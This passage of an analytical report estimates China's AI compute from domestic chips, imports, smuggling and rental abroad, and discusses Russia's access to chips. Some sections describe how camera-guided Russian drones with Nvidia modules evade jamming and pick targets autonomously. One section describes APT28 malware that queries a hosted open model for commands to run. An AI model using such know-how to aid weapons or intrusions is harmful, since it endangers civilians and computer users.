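The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote for the ChinaTalk newsletter in April 2026. It adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, all converted to H100-equivalents. His estimate is about 2.8 million (a companion article gives 2.7 million), and he was 90% confident that the true total lay between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. The central figure is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide.

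Legal imports are the easiest part to estimate, since Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. By Zakaria's count, Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted those chips. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s. H20s make up over three quarters of these chips but only about half of their computing power, because each counts as 0.15 of an H100.

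Huawei's Ascend chips supply about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that Zakaria counts as Chinese-made. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon have together sold about a million chips, but these are weak and add only 167,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria also doubts whether Chinese chips match their specifications.

Rented compute is the largest channel in his count and the least certain. He started from known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. He guessed a range for each project, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported deals. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would tell him.

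Later estimates of China's compute are higher. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) put it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian ServerNews article relaying a South China Morning Post report.

| Channel, in H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (90% range) | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
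| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | Epoch AI: Huawei will make 880,000 more in 2026 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | Perhaps 80,000 to 96,000 H200s in 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (193,500 to 1.3 million) | Epoch AI: 660,000 through 2025 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | IFP: 1 million in 2026 |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | IFP: 4.6 million in late 2026 |

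In the companion article in ChinaTalk, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino checked the April total from the demand side, by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. He put this at 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He raised the figure to 431,000 by assuming that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, and added 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, and divided the sum by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

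The match with Zakaria's total is weak evidence. Changing the last assumption to 10% would give 5.6 million, and changing it to 30% would give 1.9 million. The final step also seems to count idle time twice, since the 431,000 already includes idle chips. Dividing only the working chips (about 271,000, with training averaged over the year) by 0.2 would give 1.4 million.

China's own statistics are a better check. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, as such Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million total for Zakaria's three channels inside China.

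By the end of September 2026 the official total had risen to 2,592 exaflops, up 146% in a year, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, so this equals 2.6 million H100s on the same basis. IFP estimates 3.6 million, excluding rented chips. Either the official count misses many chips, perhaps including smuggled ones, or IFP's estimate is too high.

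### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. It estimated the flow in two ways, from the chips that disappeared outside China and from the market for them inside the country.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI built a database of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro over the diversion of about $2.5 billion of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so are missing, but they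 have not necessarily gone to China.

The researchers discounted the allegations for errors and for chips that never arrived, then scaled up for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled chips = (alleged chips × share that reached China) ÷ share of smuggling that investigators detect

The researchers put the detection rate at 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%. Their median for this method is 530,000 smuggled chips, which implies that about 130,000 of the alleged chips reached China. If that figure is held constant, a detection rate of 10% would give 1.3 million smuggled chips, and a rate of 80% would give about 160,000. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate therefore comes from the detection rate, which the researchers based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

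For the second estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and the researchers assumed each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

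The published figure is the average of the two estimates, and its range is narrower than either method gives alone. The narrowing is partly artificial because both methods rely on the same journalists and probably count some of the same chips, so an error in one could well recur in the other. The Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk reached similar totals, but ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate started from the center's model for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed heavily from it, so their agreement adds little evidence.

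Customs data offer more independent support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of compute in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when one country attributes goods to a port they only passed through. Still, a gap this large in server trade is hard to explain without smuggling.

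Smuggled chips are probably less useful than the same number of legally bought chips. Epoch AI cites dealers who described orders of 200 to 300 chips and a single order of 2,000. Clusters of that size can run models for customers or support research, but the largest training runs need tens of thousands of linked chips. Nvidia also does not service smuggled chips.

### Why the totals differ

ChinaTalk's 2.8 million and IFP's 4.6 million H100-equivalents are mostly compatible, because Zakaria counted chips through about the end of 2025 and IFP's figure is for the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is making about 880,000 H100-equivalents this year. Replacing Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling with Epoch AI's adds about 210,000, another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 480,000, and licensed H200s add perhaps 90,000. Together these come to nearly 1.7 million, close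 to the 1.8 million difference between the two figures. IFP may have divided its total differently.

The estimates of rented compute are harder to reconcile. IFP's figure for 2026 is almost the same as Zakaria's from April, yet ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents of new capacity between January and October at sites in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Zakaria's figure may therefore have included data centres still under construction. ChinaTalk has since cut its estimate of the rented share from over a third of China's compute to about a fifth. It now puts rented clusters suitable for training advanced models at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If these clusters make up nearly all of China's rented compute, the country's total would be around 6 million, well above IFP's figure.

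The choice of unit also matters more as chips change. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell family, does about 13.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers and a third of that on 8-bit numbers. The TPP formula uses whichever number format scores highest, so it counts the B300 as 3.4 H100s. Analysts who compare 8-bit speeds, as ChinaTalk does, count it as 2.3. Americans own most of the Blackwells, so the TPP method makes the American lead look larger. The 8-bit method is closer to how most laboratories have trained their models so far.

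### What renting abroad adds

Rented chips are more useful to leading Chinese laboratories than their share of total computing power suggests, because they usually sit in large, professionally run clusters of recent chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

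IFP made its forecast before the November 2026 rule on remote access. It expected the computing power China rents to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That increase is over 40% of the total growth it forecast for China. If the rule blocked all new renting but left existing contracts in place, China would have about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. Ending the existing contracts as well would reduce the total to 6 million.

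The rule will not stop Chinese companies from renting all of this compute. ChinaTalk calculates that, by the end of 2028, each tenth of it that the rule does stop will delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of training compute by a little over a month. Stopping half would therefore delay them by about six months. ChinaTalk cautions that the delay in the models themselves is probably shorter.

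The exemption for recommender systems could let much of the compute through. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Such a company could plausibly claim that many of its chips rank videos. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power in Virginia. ChinaTalk reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors, with the controls only one of several causes.

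### What happened to the H200s

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records for chip sales to China. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), and BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The approved chips would add about as much compute as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

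Few of the more than 879,000 AI chips that the US approved for sale to China reached the country. The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none. It adds that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said shipments had begun but were very few.

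Most of the deliveries then came in the last quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, its $2.4 billion of sales that quarter would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. The company's forecast includes no more of these sales (The Straits Times).

The American rules cannot explain most of the difference, because BIS had already approved the sales. Beijing blocked the H200 at customs in January and later let in only some. It had also banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell in 2026, Beijing probably kept out more than Washington did. The American controls still kept out the much stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips.

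Mast objected mainly to the buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and their 272,000 chips are 31% of the total. Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as sales intermediaries. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and the department said it had reviewed each case under the January rule.

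The percentage needs some care because, as Inquisitr notes, some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences. But Tencent, which received the largest approval of the four, had been on the list since January 2025. A listing mainly keeps a company out of Pentagon contracts. It doesn't itself forbid chip exports or show that the PLA would have used these chips. The stronger objection to selling to Alibaba is that PLA units want its models.

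### The American lead with and without sales

Just before President Trump allowed H200 sales to China, IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. Both ranges depend partly on whether developers can make good use of 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and H200s do not.

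The estimate counts only chips made in 2026, not each country's existing stock, and it leaves out rented compute. For the case with sales, IFP assumed Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies, and get 70% as much compute for the money. It also assumed they would keep smuggling some Blackwells. In some of its scenarios, the H200s sent to China took memory and factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Above all, IFP assumed Chinese regulators would block weak American chips but let companies buy the H200, and that turned out to be wrong.

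Actual figures from the licensing records can replace the assumed demand. Feith cites a later IFP estimate that the United States would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. At 8-bit precision, an H200 equals about 0.44 of a B300. The table adds different numbers of H200s to Huawei's output and treats the AMD chips as H200s, although they are somewhat faster.

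| Licensed sales to China in 2026 | Huawei's output plus sales, in B300-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62,000 to 160,000 | 43 to 111 times |
| 90,000 chips, roughly what Nvidia shipped | 102,000 to 200,000 | 34 to 68 times |
| All 879,868 approved chips | 449,000 to 547,000 | 13 to 15 times |
| All 3.4 million requested chips | 1.56 to 1.66 million | About 4 times |

These figures overstate the leads because the calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and rental. ServerNews reports that IFP estimates the overall lead in compute for training AI at about 16 times. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio but notes that China's best models are only about six months behind.

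The licence requests come closest to measuring how much computing power the controls deny China. The 3.4 million chips requested would have increased China's current computing power by about three quarters. That figure may overstate demand, because several sellers may have applied to fill the same order and buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. But it also leaves out demand for Blackwell chips, for which nobody could expect to get a licence. ChinaTalk found in the same records that ByteDance and Alibaba had sought 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned those applications without a decision.

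Buildings and electricity explain much less of the gap. China has over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity and the United States will have 56 by the end of 2026, a little over twice as much, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. These figures include data centres that do ordinary computing. China could house many more AI chips if it had them.

### Whether the controls help Huawei

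A ban can build up Huawei, as supporters of managed sales predict, only if Huawei can make more chips to sell to the extra customers.

#### Memory as the limit

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and nearly twice as many chips as in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the estimate's range. Huawei's strongest current chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which went on sale in 2022.

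Huawei cannot make many more chips because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the controls on it took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory that China can make in quantity, which makes them less useful for generating text. About 430,000 others use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

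Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia might make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year, and Huawei about 1 million. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, which would cost over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. But China's memory makers are expanding quickly. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and by then the weakness of each chip would limit Huawei more than the supply of memory would.

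#### The higher view of China's factories

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a higher estimate of China's capacity to make the processors themselves. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to be able to make millions of Ascend processors a year with less than half of its advanced capacity. They argued that published estimates of 200,000 Ascend chips were far too low, and Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for 2025 agrees with theirs.

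They too identified memory as the bottleneck, and predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make a million chips in 2026. Huawei now seems likely to make 1.5 million, but only by putting slower memory in half of them, so the prediction held for chips with HBM. They thought that with enough memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million of its 910C chips that year. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of about 0.77 H100s each, that would be 3.8 million H100-equivalents, over four times what Epoch AI now expects. If they were right about SMIC, the HBM shortage deprives China of about 3 million H100-equivalents this year, more than the shortfall in H200s.

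The HBM control would have worked better if the government had given less warning. BIS announced it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance on 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, over half of the 13 million that China acquired in total. By their figures, Samsung's shipments that month were enough for about 860,000 of the 910C chips, or some 660,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chip smuggling through 2025. Huawei had also obtained 2.9 million processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of the controls. Many of the chips that analysts count as Chinese-made therefore contain foreign parts that China can no longer easily replace.

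The dispute over Huawei's capacity makes little difference to the comparison with Nvidia, according to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, far above most public estimates at the time. Huawei's output of computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips were improving so quickly.

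#### Huawei's share at home

Huawei said in February 2026 that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales, according to ServerNews. That can only be true within China, where Nvidia was selling almost nothing. Zakaria estimates that Chinese-made chips supply about half of the compute located in China, and that Huawei's chips supply over three quarters of that half. But IFP expects American-designed chips to still supply about 65% of the compute China can use in 2027, including rented compute.

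The restrictions, along with Beijing's own limits on imports, have given Huawei most of its home market. Epoch AI describes how customers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, CANN, and help to fix them, as American laboratories did for Nvidia. This process has not gone far. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei is ahead of schedule on hardware, however, and said in the autumn that the Ascend 960DT, a chip designed for training, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early.

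#### Self-sufficiency before 2022

Supporters of the controls often point out that China decided to make its own chips long before the controls began. Patel and colleagues compare this policy with China's exclusion of Google in the 2010s, which protected its internet companies, and believe Beijing wants to control every layer of AI, from chips up. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, also describes China as aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips.

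China's goal of making its own chips is older than the controls, but the controls may still have sped up its progress. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. American restrictions very probably contributed to this. But the restrictions that forced Huawei to build factories were mainly those that cut it off from TSMC in 2020, two years before Washington restricted sales of AI chips to China as a whole. Even if Alibaba had been able to buy H200s, Huawei would still have needed a factory willing to make its chips.

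The claim that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking covers two policies with different effects. Refusing to sell finished chips gives Huawei customers, money and feedback, while refusing to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the best factory machines limits the chips it can make. The second effect is larger for now, since Huawei could sell more chips if it had the memory to make them. Licensed sales would therefore add to China's compute and take little business from Huawei, as IFP argued. That could change towards 2030, when memory is less scarce and Huawei may have to compete for buyers. A ban on Nvidia sales would then protect Huawei from competition when it could expand to meet the demand.

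### If the PLA buys Chinese

Huawei can already supply the PLA's known needs. About ten thousand chips would cover nearly everything in the public tenders, and they amount to just over 1% of the compute Huawei will make in 2026. By the more demanding estimate, a million AI agents would need nearly a quarter of Huawei's 2026 compute, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would then limit the PLA too.

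This leaves Washington with little direct leverage over China's armed forces. Supporters of managed sales value Chinese dependence on Nvidia partly because the United States could threaten to cut off the chips, but that threat works only on buyers who depend on them. Chinese commanders have good reason to avoid such dependence. China's civilian laboratories do depend on American chips, and a cutoff would affect the PLA later, when the laboratories' next models were late or weaker.

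Such a threat would also take effect slowly. According to IFP, laboratories have typically trained the most advanced models on a given generation of chips for about four years, and chips already in China would keep working through a short war. Rented compute is the exception, because an American or allied government could order a foreign data centre to cut off its Chinese customers within days. The remote access rule therefore limits China's compute now but gives up leverage that Washington could have used in a crisis.

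Cutting off chip sales makes the next threat to do so less effective. After the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying. If the PLA and China's AI laboratories both came to run on Huawei chips, Washington could apply pressure only by restricting what suppliers sell to China's chip factories. That could still matter for some years, since Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, until after 2030.

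Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes two courses for Washington, making deals with China over the controls or enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between. Permission to buy H200s becomes less valuable to Beijing as Huawei's chips improve, so if Washington means to trade it away, it would do better to do so early. Access to HBM is worth far more to Beijing because it would let Huawei use the factory capacity it already has. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese negotiators asked for HBM access in the 2025 trade talks, but not for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

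## Russia: small chips in weapons, few chips in data centres

Russia has no equivalent of Huawei, which China could fall back on if it lost every American chip. A ban may still hurt Russia's armed forces less than this suggests, because the AI they use most visibly in Ukraine runs on board drones, where a cheap edge module is enough. Ukrainian investigators keep finding Nvidia's modules in the wreckage. Russia has few data-centre chips and trails badly in large AI models, but it isn't obvious that its armed forces need many data-centre chips.

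### Nvidia modules in drones and a missile

Ukrainian specialists have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin module in at least three Russian weapons since June 2025. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská rozvědka* mentions reports of the module in other weapons, including a version of the Shahed attack drone. The table lists the specialists' findings separately from their conclusions.

| Weapon | Who examined it | What they found | What they inferred |
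|---|---|---|---|
| V2U strike drone, June 2025 | Ukraine's Defence Intelligence | Jetson Orin in a Chinese Leetop computer, one satellite receiver, a mobile-phone modem | It can navigate by camera and choose its own targets |
| Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia, May to July 2026 | Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators | Jetson Orin, camera, no antenna, terrain images, readable code | They flew without a pilot and chose their final targets |
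| S-71M cruise missile, August 2026 | Ukraine's Defence Intelligence | Jetson Orin | It may use AI |

The V2U is a small electric drone that carries up to 3.5 kilograms and flies for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. It has only one satellite receiver, so Ukraine's Defence Intelligence suspects that it navigates by camera, according to Hubina (2025), *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Its modem uses a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card, so a pilot can also fly it over the phone network. The parts alone do not show whether software or a person chose a particular target.

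In May 2026 Russia began testing the Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, with onboard AI at Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July one of these drones killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a gas station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and let software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks choose the exact target. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

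The missing antenna rules out a pilot, and Ukrainian officials say that none of the half-dozen drones in the group sent radio signals. Both facts would also fit a drone that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes, so the evidence for self-targeting is the software. The Russians had not encrypted the modules, so investigators could read the code, which they say showed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Only Ukrainian specialists have described that code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that officials showed the reporters two similar drones, but that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

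Nvidia examined the reporters' photographs and confirmed that they showed its module, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Confirming this was against the company's interest, so there is little doubt about the hardware. Software probably also chose the target on 6 July, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for that claim, and they want their allies to tighten sanctions.

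The evidence about the missile is weaker. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI (*War&Sanctions*, 2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the module as a Jetson Orin NX and suggests that it processes images from a Chinese Honpho camera to find targets. But the agency listed that camera among parts from a different weapon, the Geran-4 drone. HotHardware reports that Nvidia made the module in October 2025, while The Insider gives March 2025. Both dates are more than three years after the United States and its allies banned such exports to Russia.

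### What the module does in flight

Most attack drones need two kinds of radio signal. The drone uses satellite signals to find its position, and a separate link carries video to the pilot and commands back. Satellite signals are so faint when they reach the ground that even a weak transmitter can drown them out. The pilot's signal is vulnerable because a jammer can be much closer to the drone than the pilot is. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 20 kilometres from the drone and a jammer transmitting at the same power is one kilometre from it, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger.

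A Jetson module lets a drone do without either signal. On the way to the target, a program compares the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain and corrects the course. Without these corrections, a heading error of two degrees would put the drone about a kilometre off after 30 kilometres. Near the target, an object detector marks objects it has learned to recognise, and the program picks one and steers to keep it centred in the picture until impact. Even the large detector described earlier would use only about 5% of the Orin NX's advertised speed.

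Jammers have no effect on a drone that neither receives nor transmits radio signals. Defenders can't detect it by its transmissions, and its operators are harder to locate. The Russians know how useful that protection is because their drone unit Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone operators by tracing their control signals, as Sokolov describes in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

Meduza reports that, until recently, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of an attack. The pilot picks a target and the software keeps tracking it after the link fails. This is simpler than finding a target unaided, which can go wrong, as the crash of 6 July shows. Fog and smoke also block a camera's view, and fighting can change the ground so much that old photographs no longer match it. Ukraine has been testing its own self-targeting systems in occupied Crimea,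 according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

### Denying a product that anyone can buy

Jetson modules fall below the AI chip thresholds, so a dealer in Shenzhen can generally stock them lawfully and sell them to any civilian. The wider sanctions still forbid anyone from sending them to Russia.

Nvidia said it makes the modules for students, developers and start-ups and does not sell them in Russia. It also said that many resellers offer used ones and that it cannot track products after they are sold. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but it is hard to see how any manufacturer could track second-hand circuit boards. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider.

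Evading the ban costs Russia little. If it needed 10,000 modules a year, normally priced at $500 each, and smugglers charged four times that price, it would pay $20 million, which is trivial in a war budget. Without packaging, the modules would fit into a few large suitcases.

Nvidia could require buyers to activate each module online, as phone makers do. But a Chinese reseller could activate it before sending it on to Russia, and the extra step would inconvenience honest customers. Russia could also switch to weaker Chinese chips. The RK3588, which Chinese companies sell on hobbyist boards, has an advertised speed of 6 trillion operations a second. That is too slow to run the largest detector at full frame rate, but more than enough for the smallest version, which needs about 0.26 trillion and misses more targets.

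Better policing of Chinese resellers could still temporarily interrupt deliveries and push up prices, but it would probably not leave Russia unable to run a detector on a drone.

### Few chips for large models

Russian developers are three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to a government-backed AI centre at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, whose website Sokolov cites. He was writing about December 2025. Three to five years earlier, the leading American models ranged from GPT-3 to the first ChatGPT. Officials have little reason to understate Russia's progress, although a gloomy assessment can help to get a bigger budget. The estimate describes the models Russian companies can build, but Russians can use better ones by downloading Chinese models.

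Some banned chips reach Russia. In December 2025 a Russian manufacturer, Delta Computers, advertised a server called the Delta Sprut XL that takes up to twenty Nvidia H200s. Its founder, Andrey Chernyshev, had said earlier that year that the company was "unfortunately, for now" using foreign chips. Twenty H200s have about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, so one full server could hold four copies of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. The data sheet lists what the server can hold, but not how many Delta has sold or whether it could get enough chips to fill them.

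Zuhair's *Russia Is Reportedly Getting Access To NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* describes an earlier case in which the chips reportedly came through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Bloomberg, which broke that story in 2024, counted 1,111 Dell servers shipped to Russia between April and August of that year. Each server holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have brought in nearly 9,000. Those chips would have about 0.2% of the computing power that IFP attributes to China, but that is a lot for Russia.

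Russia cannot easily replace such imports. Its chip factories were working at 65 nanometres in March 2024 (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024, *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*), and the official plan is to master 28 nanometres by 2030. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, was made at 28 nanometres. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of 736, which is less than a twentieth of an H100's, and it could only run models that had already been trained. A Russian equivalent would be of little use in a data centre, though it would be fast enough to guide a drone.

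China is the other possible supplier. *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (Bryanski, 2026) reported in May that German Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank, hoped to run its chatbot on Chinese chips. Gref had earlier called graphics cards the hardest hardware to replace (Marrow, *Russia's Sberbank CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace*). Huawei already cannot meet demand from its Chinese customers. ByteDance alone has committed $5.6 billion to Huawei's Ascend 950PR, Tom's Hardware reported, so Sberbank will have to compete with much larger orders. The American controls on high-bandwidth memory may do more to keep data-centre chips from Russia than the direct ban, because they limit what Huawei can make.

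Sanctions explain only part of Russia's lag in AI. If the roughly 9,000 chips in the Indian shipments had all been in one well-run cluster, they could have repeated the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about two weeks, but matching the training of Grok 4 would have taken over five years. So the chip shortage rules out a leading model but doesn't explain why no Russian company has produced a model like V3. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev attributes Russia's weakness partly to sanctions, but also to the war, the emigration of specialists, weak property rights and courts that depend on the state.

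### Whether Russia's armed forces need more chips

A shortage of data-centre chips does not seem to limit the AI in Russian drones. A military laboratory with a single Sprut XL could train an object detector and adapt an open model to its own documents. A month after the invasion, Margarita Konaev of CSET said in Fortune (2022) that chip sanctions could hinder Russia's ability to build autonomous drones. The sanctions may have delayed the work, but by 2026 Russia was testing such drones on a city.

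Russia's military hackers need little hardware for some uses of AI. KCSI, the intelligence studies centre at King's College London, reports that APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, wrote malware that sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model runs on the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and returns commands that the malware carries out on the victim's computer. KCSI also reports that Google and OpenAI caught Russian state hackers using Gemini and ChatGPT to write malicious code.

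KCSI treats this as evidence that Russia depends on foreign AI because it lacks the chips to develop its own. Russia does depend on foreign models, but this case is weak evidence that a chip shortage is the reason. A 32-billion-parameter model fits on a single H100, so APT28 could surely have hosted it. Calling a public service was probably more convenient, since malware cannot carry a 64-gigabyte model onto a victim's computer. Traffic to a popular American website also looks less suspicious than traffic to a server in Moscow.

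A shortage would matter more if Russia wanted to run thousands of AI agents, or to run large models over a constant flow of drone video. The Indian shipments would cover the roughly 20 to 200 chips per thousand agents estimated earlier, but only if the armed forces had received them. Sokolov reports that Russia's weapons programme for 2027 to 2036 calls for AI in nuclear forces, air defence, electronic warfare and command systems, but does not say how much computing that would take. No public count of Russia's AI chips is as detailed as those for China.

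President Putin said in November 2025 that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable", but Russia's armed forces have no good alternative to foreign large models. Russia gets new open models only when foreign laboratories release them, so the chip controls on China affect Russia indirectly. If a chip shortage delays DeepSeek's next open model by six months, Russia also gets it six months late.

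### What sanctions have done to arms production

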